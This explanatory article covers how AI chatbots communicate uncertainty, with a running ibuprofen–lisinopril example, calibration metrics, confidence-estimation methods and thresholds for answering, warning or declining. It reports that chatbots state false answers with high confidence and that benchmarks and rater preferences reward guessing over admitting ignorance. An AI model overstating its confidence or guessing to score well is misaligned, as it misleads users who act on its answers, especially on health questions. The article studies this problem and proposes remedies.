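# How AI systems should communicate the limits of their own knowledge

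## What an AI system can be unsure about

A language model is a program that produces text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini let people converse with one. People ask them about medicines, law, history and much else, and the answers are written in the same even tone whether they are right or wrong. Uncertainty communication is the practice of telling a reader how far to trust a claim. Weather forecasters, climate scientists and doctors worked on it for decades before chatbots existed, but machine learning researchers took it up late. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) identified 53 papers on how language models put their uncertainty into words, the earliest from 2022.

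Someone might ask an AI system whether they can take ibuprofen while on lisinopril. Ibuprofen is a common painkiller, one of the non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs (NSAIDs), and lisinopril lowers blood pressure. Britain's National Health Service lists ibuprofen among the medicines that may not mix well with lisinopril. The US label for lisinopril, published by the drug regulator, the FDA (2025), is more specific. In patients who are elderly, are short of fluid (including anyone on a diuretic, or water pill) or have weak kidneys, the combination may damage kidney function, possibly causing acute kidney failure. The damage is usually reversible. NSAIDs may also reduce lisinopril's effect on blood pressure.

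### Three bad answers

Suppose a chatbot answers, "Yes, the two are safe together," but when the same model is asked the same question ten times, it answers "yes" six times and "no" four times. The answer is then a guess, and the user can't tell that from the sentence. The user needed to know how likely the claim is to be true.

Another answer might be: "Research shows that ibuprofen does not harm the kidneys of people with high blood pressure." *Cardiorenal Safety of OTC Analgesics* (White, Kloner and colleagues, 2018) describes a supporting randomized trial, which compared ibuprofen with two other painkillers in 25 patients aged 60 or over, all with high blood pressure and mildly impaired kidneys. Their kidney measurements did not change significantly. But the trial lasted only seven days, and the patients' blood pressure drug was hydrochlorothiazide, a diuretic, rather than lisinopril.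 The trial was also too small to rule out uncommon harms. Even if all 25 patients had taken ibuprofen, there would be a 78% chance that none of them experienced a harm that affects one patient in a hundred. The user would need to know how strong this evidence is.

The label supports every word of the answer "Ibuprofen can weaken lisinopril's effect, so keep an eye on your blood pressure." The answer is still dangerous for a 75-year-old with failing kidneys, because the risk that matters most to that person depends on kidney function, which the answer leaves out. The user needed to know what was missing. An answer may fail to mention a known unknown, which is a specific fact that the answer depends on and that the system can tell it lacks, such as this user's kidney function. It may also fail to mention a scope limit, which is a boundary of time, place, population, sources or skill beyond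 which nobody should trust the answer, such as the fact that the trial covered only seven days.

Researchers already distinguish the probability of a claim from the strength of the evidence for it. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019) separates direct from indirect uncertainty. According to *This Is What We Don't Know*, a paper on risk assessment, direct uncertainty concerns likelihoods and the range of outcomes, while indirect uncertainty concerns the quality of the underlying knowledge. Confusing the two causes problems even among professionals. The US National Research Council's *Communicating Forecast Uncertainty* (2006) describes seasonal weather maps that mark some regions "Equal Chances" of a warm, normal or cool season. Forecasters used the label where none of their tools had shown any skill, but a reader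 could as easily think they had evidence that the odds were equal. The probabilities are the same in both cases, but only in the second are they based on evidence.

Personal information that only the user knows does not clearly fit into that pair. Abbasian, Farahani and colleagues (2026) treat it as a separate problem in *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries*. Their example is "What should I take for a headache?" The wording is clear and the medical knowledge exists, but the right answer depends on whether the user is pregnant, takes a blood thinner or has liver disease. The system cannot look up an allergy that the user never mentioned, and a better estimate of the model's uncertainty helps little because it does not show which question to ask.

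In a test on 1,034 synthetic patient cases, researchers hid about half of each patient's symptoms. Five language models, among them GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, named the exact diagnosis in at most 11% of cases, and rewording the question did not solve the problem. Answering "viral sinusitis" every time would have scored 29%. When a separate program first asked follow-up questions and passed on the replies, accuracy rose to between 58% and 71%. Some of that gain was built into the design, since the questions recovered symptoms the researchers had hidden. Even without follow-up, though, the models put the illness in the right broad category at least 75% of the time. Missing information mostly limited how specific an answer could safely be, so a system that lacks a fact can often still give a useful, less specific answer.

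An answer can also leave out important information even when every sentence in it is accurate. In *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information*, Sametinger, Maas and colleagues (2026) checked two chatbots' answers about 20 cancer drugs against hospital fact sheets. Median accuracy was 100% for both chatbots, but median completeness was 61% for one and 74% for the other. Completeness was lowest on the question about precautions. The answers date from June 2024, so these results don't show how current chatbots perform.

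Newer models still have the problem, though it is hard to say how badly. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 health conversations and gave the rest to four models from 2026. Two independent clinicians graded a blinded sample of 50 replies for whether they acknowledged the gap, hedged or asked a question. One clinician passed 52% of them, the other 70%. Many of the deletions cut a word in half, and some left a question that a model could still answer properly. On the 28 replies where Afrasyab judged that clinically relevant information was missing, the pass rates were 46% and 68%. The clinicians' disagreement also suggests that people do not yet agree on what a good reply to an incomplete question looks like.

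### Why fluent wording is no evidence

The way a language model produces text makes it a bad idea to judge its answers by how they sound, though readers would like to, as they do with other people.

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given all the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the computation. In the main phase of training, called pretraining, developers adjust the model's internal numbers until it gives high probability to the text in an enormous collection of documents. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains that the model learns spelling because spelling follows patterns that recur in almost every document. A stranger's birthday follows no pattern and may appear only once, in an obituary, so pretraining does not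 reliably teach it. The model still learns that a sentence about a birthday contains a date. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the birthday is in autumn.

They also prove a lower bound on such errors. It relies on an argument, going back to Alan Turing, that uses the number of facts appearing exactly once in the training data to estimate how many facts the data never covered. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The bound assumes that the model's probabilities roughly fit the text it learned from, as they tend to after pretraining. Later training can make this assumption false, for instance by making "I don't know" a more probable output.

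A model learns grammar and tone from patterns that appear billions of times in its training data, but a fact stated in the same sentence may rest on almost no data. The model computes a probability for each word, but ordinary chat output leaves it out, so the word "safe" looks the same on the screen whether its probability was 0.55 or 0.99. The system's wording can indicate how accurate an answer is likely to be only if developers train or build the system to do this.

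As of early 2025, this had not happened to any useful degree. Ulmer and colleagues cite a March 2025 test by the *Columbia Journalism Review* in which chatbots had to identify news articles from excerpts. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time, hedged in 7.5% of its responses and never declined to answer. Even if every hedged answer was wrong, almost nine in ten of the wrong answers carried no warning.

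### Missing knowledge and chance in the world

Some uncertainty can be resolved with more information. A model that is unsure whether ibuprofen interacts with lisinopril could resolve this by checking the drug label. Other uncertainty remains however much anyone reads. The Japanese cohort study *NSAID-Induced acute kidney injury risk in patients on renin-angiotensin system inhibitors* followed 41,904 people who added an NSAID to a diuretic and a blood pressure drug from the broad family that includes lisinopril. Of these, 54 developed acute kidney injury, about 1 in 780, which was roughly twice the rate without the NSAID. A doctor who knew these figures still could not have predicted which 54 people would be affected.

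Statisticians call uncertainty that more information could remove epistemic, and uncertainty due to chance aleatoric. A user can reduce the first kind by looking something up, asking a pharmacist or getting a blood test, but can only decide whether the risk is worth taking when the outcome depends on chance. If a system describes both kinds as "some uncertainty", the user can't tell which response makes sense. The user also can't tell whether the system is nearly certain that the risk is small or has no idea whether there is a risk.

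The boundary between aleatoric uncertainty (chance) and epistemic uncertainty (missing knowledge) is less firm than the names suggest. If a database records only age and prescriptions, then who gets kidney injury looks like chance. Once each patient's kidney function is added, some of that apparent chance turns out to have been missing knowledge. The position paper *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) lists conflicting definitions. One defines aleatoric uncertainty as the error that the best model of a given type would still make with unlimited data. Another counts only variation in the outcome itself and excludes errors that arise because the model type is too simple. A third treats both terms as labels that the practitioner chooses. The paper concludes that the two-way split does not fit conversations with a language model, and that research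 should turn to how systems detect, handle and communicate uncertainty with users. That seems right as a warning against just reporting a score for each type, but it is still useful to ask whether finding something out would help.

### Calibration and faithful expression

Even a single stated probability can be "honest" in two senses, by matching the facts or by matching the model's own signals.

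An AI system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the claims to which it gives 80% confidence turn out to be true. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a rain forecaster. It should rain on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, and likewise for every other probability the forecaster uses. One dry day after a 90% forecast doesn't show that the forecaster is poorly calibrated, because calibration is a property of a large set of answers. There are several ways to measure it.

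Faithful expression is agreement between stated confidence and model confidence. Stated confidence is how certain the words or numbers sound to a reader. Model confidence is how likely the answer is to be right according to the model's own signals, such as how often it repeats the answer when asked the question again. Faithfulness does not depend on whether the answer is actually correct. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) gives the usual formula, which is 1 minus the average gap between how decisive each sentence sounds and the model's confidence in it, both scored from 0 to 1. For example, if one sentence of a two-sentence answer sounds fully certain (1.0) but has a model confidence of 0.6, and the other sentence matches exactly, the gaps are 0.4 and 0. Their average is 0.2, so the answer scores 0.8.

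A system can be calibrated without expressing its confidence faithfully. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) describes a hypothetical system that attaches 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If the model's confidence is 0.95 on the capital of France and 0.25 on an obscure birthday, stating 60% for both misreports both.

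A model's words can also match its internal confidence when that confidence is misplaced. Suppose a model learned from text that repeats outdated claims about drug interactions. For each of 100 questions, it gives the same answer every time, says it is nearly certain, and is right on 60. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" and accept that only better knowledge will fix them. They still argue for faithful expression because it is achievable, since the system has to match its words to its own internal state, which is available to it, rather than to the whole world. This is a fairly convincing engineering argument, but a patient who acts on an honest mistake gets no benefit from the honesty, so calibration has to remain a goal as well.

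Calibration and faithfulness together still don't cover the missing kidney test. Imagine that the drug combination is harmless for 95% of the people who ask about it, and that a chatbot tells everyone who asks that it is 95% sure they will be fine. That statement is calibrated across the whole group and can also be faithful, but the other 5% get a wrong answer that one question about their kidneys might have prevented. Yona and colleagues make the related point that a single score is not enough and that a hedge should reflect the source of the doubt. "It depends what you meant" and "I do not recall" call for different reactions from the user. The National Research Council passed on the same advice to weather forecasters 20 years earlier, telling them to explain why information is uncertain as well as say that it is.

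### What climate panels and weather forecasters can teach

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, and the national weather services have had to explain expert uncertainty to non-experts. The IPCC uses one scale for likelihood and another for confidence, a judgement of how well the evidence supports a finding. Weather services use percentages and standard phrases for rain and storms. Outside researchers have asked lay readers what these terms mean to them, and forecasts can be checked against the weather within days, but chatbots have no comparable record.

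That record also includes mistakes, which are at least as useful. In 1997 the US weather service issued its flood outlook for Grand Forks, North Dakota, as two numbers with no margin of error. The forecasters knew they were predicting an uncertain, record-breaking event, but residents generally did not realize that the river could go much higher, which it did. According to an analysis cited by the National Research Council, the crest was within the error expected for such a forecast, so the forecasters could have published that margin. A chatbot makes the same mistake when it gives its best guess without saying how uncertain it is.

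The comparison is weaker when it comes to how the statements are produced. IPCC authors work in panels over years and argue about the wording of each finding. Forecasters issue the same few kinds of statement every day, on a fixed scale, and soon see how each one turned out. A chatbot answers any question immediately and on its own, including on subjects where no scale exists, and usually nobody reports back whether the answer was right. That feedback is presumably much of what keeps forecasters calibrated, so copying their phrases would not make a chatbot calibrated. The evidence about readers should carry over better, since the people who misread forecasts also use chatbots. A chatbot also has an advantage over a panel or forecast map because it can ask the user for relevant details, such as whether they have kidney problems, before it answers.

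## Estimating how likely an answer is to be right

Users rarely report whether an answer was right, so developers need another way to estimate how far to trust it. They mostly use the probabilities the model computes for its tokens, the agreement among repeated answers to the same question, or a number the model gives when prompted to rate how sure it is. All three are meant to measure the model's confidence, and all three can be high when the answer is wrong.

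### Token probabilities

A model's token probabilities provide an estimate as soon as the answer is complete. Suppose a program asks a model the question about ibuprofen and lisinopril and allows only "yes" or "no". If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6, the program can take that as the model's confidence in "yes". For a longer answer, the program multiplies the probabilities of the tokens, so three tokens at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 give about 0.68. This takes almost no extra computation, because the model already calculates the token probabilities when it generates the answer.

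Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of one particular wording, which can be much lower than the probability of the claim it expresses. Asked whether two drugs can be taken together, a model might give "Yes", "They're safe together" and "That combination is fine" a probability of 0.3 each. Each answer looks doubtful, although the claim they share has a probability of 0.9. Long answers also get low probabilities whatever their content, because every extra token multiplies the total by a number below one. Averaging over the tokens removes that effect, but most tokens in a sentence are words like "the" and "with", and their high probabilities can hide a low probability for the dose.

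The probability a model assigns to its answer can also be misleading when the model writes out its reasoning first. Once the reasoning has ended with "so the combination is safe", the model gives "yes" a probability close to 1, even if the earlier steps were weak.

Outside developers often can't get the probabilities, because many commercial models are available only through interfaces that don't provide them (Wang and Zhang, 2026, *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*). The company that runs the model still has them, so this is more of an obstacle for researchers and app makers than for the makers of the big chatbots.

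### Agreement among repeated answers

A program can also send a model the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. The answers can differ because the model picks each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks a less probable one.

The program then has to decide which answers mean the same thing, since "3 July" and "the third of July" agree and "3 July" and "3 June" don't. In a common method called semantic entropy, a smaller language model judges whether each answer implies the other, and answers that imply each other go into one group. If p is the share of answers in a group, the score is

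entropy = −Σ p × ln(p)

where the sum runs over the groups. Ten identical answers score 0. The six "yes" and four "no" answers to the ibuprofen question score 0.67, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two groups. The score is not a probability, so a developer who wants one has to convert it, for instance by checking how often past answers with similar scores were right. A simpler option is to use the share of the largest group, here 60%.

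Repetition measures how stable the model's answer is. It needs no access to the model's internals, but generating five answers takes about five times as much compute as generating one, and comparing them takes more. Five is also a small sample, so a model that answers "yes" 60% of the time will still give five identical answers in about 9% of cases. The grouping can also fail on long answers, which may agree on everything except the one number that matters.

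A more serious problem is that a model can repeat the same error every time, such as an outdated claim from its training data. The entropy is then 0, and taking a hundred samples would only show more precisely what the model tends to write.

Rewording a question catches some errors that repeating it misses. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reports a test of four older or smaller models on 402 questions, each asked in seven equivalent wordings with five samples per wording. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and question set, a pair of answers was more likely to include one right and one wrong answer if the wordings differed than if they were the same. For Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit popular misconceptions, this happened in 17.2% of pairs with different wordings and 6.6% of pairs with the same wording. The exception was a model that got only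 about 1% of one question set right, so neither rewording nor repetition had much chance to change the outcome.

### Asking the model for a number

The easiest method for an outsider is to ask the model, in the prompt, how likely its answer is to be right on a scale from 0 to 100. The model generates this number the same way it generates the rest of its answer, so the number isn't guaranteed to be accurate either, though training can help. The number can also change with the wording of the prompt, and Wang and Zhang warn that it may reflect a learned style of communication. The typical failure is that the model gives high numbers for right and wrong answers alike.

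A better prompt has the model list several candidate answers, including "none of the above", with probabilities that add up to 100%. A model that gives Paris 62% then has only 38% left for London, Berlin and everything else. If asked about each answer separately, the model could give 90% to both Paris and London.

### Scoring the estimates

To find out whether any of these numbers deserve trust, researchers collect many answers, check them and compare the confidence with the results. The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts the answers into groups with similar confidence, often ten bands from 0–10% up to 90–100%, and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

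ECE = Σ (n ÷ N) × |accuracy − confidence|

Here n is the number of answers in a group, N is the total number of answers, and accuracy and confidence are averages for that group. A lower value is better.

The Brier score works answer by answer:

Brier score = (1 ÷ N) × Σ (confidence − result)²

The result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At 90% confidence, a right answer adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 to the sum and a wrong one adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, so confident errors raise the sum a lot. Lower is better here too.

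Take 100 answers with three levels of confidence:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 0.10 | 8.5 |
| 70% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 0 | 6.3 |
| 50% | 20 | 8 | 40% | 0.10 | 5.0 |

The calibration error is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.07. The squared errors add up to 19.8, which gives a Brier score of 0.198.

Of the 100 answers, 69 are right, so a system that said "69%" every time would have a calibration error of exactly 0. But like Yona and colleagues' system that always says 60%, it would not show which answers to doubt, and its Brier score would be 0.214, worse than the original 0.198. The original percentages were a little too high at both ends, but 40 of the 69 right answers were given 90%, and most of the answers given 50% were wrong. Correcting the percentages to 80%, 70% and 40% would improve the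 Brier score only slightly, to 0.191. In this example, telling right answers from wrong ones improves the Brier score about three times as much as fixing the calibration does.

*CALIBER* (2026), a paper on confidence in models that reason before answering, gives this as the reason to report ECE and the Brier score together with AUROC, a measure of sorting. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The example scores 0.67, while giving "69%" every time scores 0.5, the same as tossing a coin.

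### Which methods work best

Wang and Zhang tested 24 black-box methods, which use only a model's visible output, on the same models and questions. The models were Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini. Three datasets had open-ended questions: TriviaQA (trivia), HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts) and CoQA (questions in a conversation about a text). A fourth, TruthfulQA, was multiple-choice. Wang and Zhang used 500 questions from each dataset for scoring and 50 for tuning. Methods that relied on repetition took five samples, and GPT-5.1 graded the open-ended answers.

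These are averages over the four models and the three open-ended datasets:

| Method | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convert the answer's hedges into a number | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Ask once for a confidence number | 0.72 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Ask once for several candidates with probabilities | 0.77 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Check the answer for contradictions with the samples | 0.78 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
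| Ask for a number under prompts urging more or less caution | 0.83 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Ask five times for several candidates with probabilities | 0.83 | 0.09 | 0.13 |

Asking for a single confidence number worked badly mainly on hard questions. Qwen3-4B, the smallest model, got 26% of the HotpotQA questions right with an ECE of 0.64, which implies an average confidence of around 90%. Asking for several candidates cut much of this overconfidence. On average it also separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as semantic entropy did, and it required one slightly longer answer instead of five extra ones. For a developer who can run the model only once, it looks like the best choice. A developer who can run it five times would do better to combine the two methods, though even with an AUROC of 0.83, the wrong answer gets the higher confidence in about one in six pairs of a right and a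 wrong answer.

More sampling doesn't always improve calibration. On the CoQA questions, GPT-5-mini was right 95.6% of the time, and when asked once for its confidence, it had an ECE of 0.01. Averaging over five samples raised the ECE to 0.11, probably because a few stray answers lowered a confidence that had been about right. But the ECE of 0.01 makes the model look better at judging its answers than it was. Its Brier score was 0.0413, only slightly better than the 0.0421 it would have scored by giving every answer 95.6%. GPT-5-mini was well calibrated there mostly because it was nearly always right and nearly always sure, much like the system that gives "69%" every time.

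The results on TruthfulQA fit the worry about repeated errors. The AUROC of semantic entropy fell to 0.69, while asking the model five times for several candidate answers reached 0.84, and having it argue for every option before assigning probabilities reached 0.86. A model that has absorbed a popular misconception will tend to repeat it when asked the same question again, but considering alternatives may lead it to assign them some probability. The evidence for this explanation is only suggestive, because the multiple-choice format may account for part of the difference.

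The better of the two methods that reword the question had an average AUROC of 0.78 on the open-ended questions, no higher than the best method that repeats the same wording. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* found that rewording exposes more variation, but apparently much of that variation doesn't help to separate right answers from wrong ones.

No method performed best for every model and dataset, and the test conditions were favorable to all of them. The questions were short and had known answers, and the test included no long conversations or tools. Methods whose scores are not probabilities also had 50 questions from the same dataset for tuning. A chatbot that gets questions on unrelated topics, such as car insurance and kidney disease, has no such set.

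### How well current models do

*ConfidenceBench* (July 2026) gives all three figures needed to judge newer and larger models. The last column of this table shows the Brier score each model would have got if its confidence in every answer had equaled its overall accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
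| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 83% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 77% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75% | 0.141 | 0.149 | 0.190 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The best models' confidence estimates are informative, since they score far better than a constant estimate would. Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimates were no more informative than its average accuracy, and users of Flash-Lite would have been better off ignoring its confidence. Claude Opus 4.6 was barely more accurate than Opus 4.5 but had half the calibration error, so better calibration does not come only from knowing more. A human tester had the lowest calibration error.

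A September audit of models that answer questions by working through documents is less encouraging. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol gave an average confidence of about 98% but was right about 82% of the time. When the relevant evidence was buried, it gave 118 of 123 answers a confidence of 90% or more, and 22 of those were wrong. Four of the five answers with lower confidence were also wrong, so a lower number was a useful warning, but it appeared on only 4 of the 26 wrong answers. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the easier condition and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried. GPT-5.6-sol's gap between confidence and accuracy is more than twice the calibration error of GPT-5 in *ConfidenceBench*. The tests differ too much to show whether the newer model is worse or the task is harder, but good calibration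 on one kind of question is weak evidence of good calibration on another.

A single accuracy score can also overstate how reliably a model answers correctly. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The questions come in families of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated attempts and across the variants in a family, their average fell to 85.8%. The best of them scored 92.4%, and Faisal (2026) identifies it as GPT-6.2 Astra in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

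These rates do not carry over to ordinary use. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four attempts, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. They also measured correctness rather than confidence. Still, the results matter for anyone estimating confidence from a single answer, because a model that has just counted the mugs correctly may miscount them in a slightly different picture. More encouragingly, the five best models reached 100% when allowed four attempts, so many of their errors are intermittent and can be detected by repeating or rewording the question.

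Forecasting is in one respect a harder test of confidence, because nobody knows the answer when the model gives its probability. AI systems have also improved most visibly in this area. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots with ten professional forecasters on Metaculus, an online forecasting platform. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, they had led by 20 points.

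*Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) defines the score for an event that happens as 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability to the professionals'. If the professionals gave such an event 60%, a 20-point deficit means the bots gave it 49%, and a 0.26-point deficit means they gave it 59.8%. The best individual professionals were still ahead in the summer, when four of the ten beat every bot. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute reached a similar conclusion on a separate benchmark in its post *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Superforecasters are people with exceptional records of predicting events.

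AI systems can match professionals at giving probabilities for elections and petrol prices, yet a chatbot's answers given with 98% confidence are wrong almost one time in five. Much of the difference is probably due to how the forecasting bots work. In the spring tournament, Metaculus's own bots searched the news, wrote down how the event could and could not happen, forecast five times and combined the results. On yes-or-no questions, the team was then scored on the median of ten bots' forecasts. Adding more bots did not help. In the summer, a team of all 274 trailed the professionals by 12 points. So the overconfidence of a single quick answer can be removed, but this takes extra computation, and developers have to decide which questions justify it.

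## Deciding when to answer plainly, add a warning or decline

Once a system has estimated how likely its answer is to be right, it can give the answer plainly, add a warning, or decline to answer. The sensible choice depends on how much a mistake would harm the user. In practice, the way developers test and train models has mostly pushed them toward the plain answer, regardless of the potential harm.

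### Why guessing pays

Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, so "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer. A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, while abstaining earns 0. Even a random guess at someone's birthday has about one chance in 365 of earning the point. Kalai and colleagues prove that under right-or-wrong grading, abstaining is never the best response, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers.

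Suppose two models each know the answers to 70 of 100 questions. One declines to answer the remaining 30, while the other guesses and gets 6 right. A benchmark that counts only correct answers gives the first model 70 points and the second 76, without penalizing the second for its 24 false answers. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks in 2025 and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies from 1 to 10, and under its rubric "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains invented facts.

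Human preferences add to the problem. In one common training method, people rate a model's replies, and developers train a second model to predict those ratings, then use its predictions to reward the first model. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so a made-up answer can earn a higher reward than an admission of ignorance. Better benchmarks would not fix this bias, because it comes from the raters.

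Researchers have published many tests for hallucinations, meaning plausible falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues doubt that more of these tests will help much, since a model that does well on one by abstaining still loses points on all other tests. They want to change how the main benchmarks are scored.

### Charging for wrong answers

Their proposal is to choose a confidence threshold t and add an instruction to every question. It tells the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t ÷ (1 − t) points. The expected score from answering is

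p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

Multiplying this by (1 − t) gives p − t, which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. So to maximize its expected score, a model should answer when its chance of being right is above the threshold and abstain when it is below.

At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3 points. If a model is 80% likely to be right, answering earns an average of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points. At 70%, answering loses an average of 0.2 points, so the model should decline. In the example with 100 questions, the guessing model's score falls from 76 to 76 − 24 × 3 = 4, while the other model's score stays at 70. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 50% and 9 points at a threshold of 90%.

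Exam boards have used similar penalties, for example in several Indian entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT, and told candidates the rule in advance. Kalai and colleagues think stating the penalty matters for models too. If it is secret, cautious models rank higher when it is harsh and bold models rank higher when it is mild, so the ranking partly reflects how well each developer guessed the penalty. If the confidence threshold t is stated, the same model can do well at every setting. A model that is 80% sure of an answer should give it at t = 0.75 and withhold it at t = 0.9. Testers can check this by running the same questions at several thresholds, without asking the model for a percentage.

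The scheme is cruder than a real conversation. It treats a wrong film title and a wrong drug dose as equally bad, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, and it omits other ways of showing doubt, such as hedging or asking a question. Web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess when the search is inconclusive.

### When the user can check

A user who gets a doubtful answer can often look it up. That makes a third option worthwhile, and it changes the threshold.

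Suppose that a right answer is worth 10 to the user, acting on a wrong one costs 90, and checking costs 5 in time and trouble. Assume also that a user checks whenever there is a warning, and that checking always finds the truth. A plain answer is then worth

10p − 90(1 − p) = 100p − 90

An answer with a warning is worth 10 − 5 = 5, however likely it was to be right, because the user gains 10 by ending up with the truth and loses 5 by checking. The plain answer is better only if 100p − 90 is more than 5, so p, the probability that the answer is right, must be above 95%.

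If the user had no way to check, the alternative would be to decline, which is worth 0, so the threshold would be 90%. This matches Kalai and colleagues' rule, in which a loss nine times the gain corresponds to t = 0.9. Between 90% and 95%, a plain answer is better than declining but worse than a warning. At 93%, for instance, a plain answer is worth 3 and a warning is worth 5.

In general, if a right answer is worth V, a wrong one costs L and a check costs C, a plain answer is best when

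p > 1 − C ÷ (V + L)

as long as the check costs less than the right answer is worth. With V fixed at 10, the threshold moves like this:

| Situation | Cost of acting on a wrong answer | Cost of a check | A plain answer is best above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 90 | 5 | 95% |
| Easier check | 90 | 1 | 99% |
| Harder check | 90 | 8 | 92% |
| Higher stakes | 990 | 5 | 99.5% |
| Lower stakes | 10 | 5 | 75% |

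Higher stakes call for more warnings and, less obviously, so does easier checking. A warning helps only if the user then checks the answer, and an easy check is worth making even when the doubt is small. A chatbot that links to the right page of a drug label therefore has reason to say "check this" more often than one that leaves the user to search. Once the burden of checking reaches 10, a check isn't worth making, and the threshold stays at 90%.

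Real checks can fail. If a check gives the right answer 98% of the time and otherwise leaves the user acting on a wrong one, the threshold in the starting example drops from 95% to 93%. The threshold there is always five percentage points below the reliability of the check, so sending people to a poor source is a weak substitute for a good answer.

So far, declining has never been better than warning, because we have assumed that every warned user checks the answer. Some people will act on a warned answer without checking, and experiments would have to measure how many. Suppose 80% check, and a user who is told "I don't know" gives up, which is worth 0. A warned answer is then worth 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × (100p − 90), which is above 0 only when p is above 70%. The system should answer plainly above 95%, warn between 70% and 95%, and decline below 70%. If only half of warned users check, it should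 decline below 85%. The upper threshold stays at 95% because, in this model, ignoring a warning leaves a user no worse off than getting no warning.

By these numbers, the model that answered "yes" six times in ten to the ibuprofen question should tell the user that it doesn't know whether the combination is safe and refer them to the label or a pharmacist.

Instead of declining outright, a model can often give a partial or less specific answer that it is confident in. Kalai and colleagues describe the ideal as the most useful response in which the model's confidence meets a threshold t. A model that can't give someone's exact birthday might still be sure enough to say "in autumn". On the drug question, a model might be unsure whether the combination is safe for this user but nearly certain that weak kidneys make it more dangerous, and it can state that risk plainly.

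All of this assumes that the model's confidence matches its accuracy. In the September audit, GPT-5.6-sol's confidence averaged about 98%, but its accuracy was about 82%. A plain answer in the starting example is worth 8 at 98% accuracy and −8 at 82%, so a developer who applied the 95% rule to the model's own confidence estimates would allow plain answers that do more harm than good. A developer has to correct those estimates, or raise the threshold to compensate, before a rule like this is useful.

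### Warning too often

A cautious developer might conclude that it is safest to warn about everything. The same arithmetic shows why it isn't. Take 1,000 questions with the starting values, of which the model answers 900 at 98% confidence and 100 at 60%, and suppose that both figures are accurate:

| Policy | Value of the 900 confident answers | Value of the 100 doubtful answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
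| Never warn | 7,200 | −3,000 | 4,200 |
| Always warn | 4,500 | 500 | 5,000 |
| Warn only about the doubtful answers | 7,200 | 500 | 7,700 |
| Decline everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |

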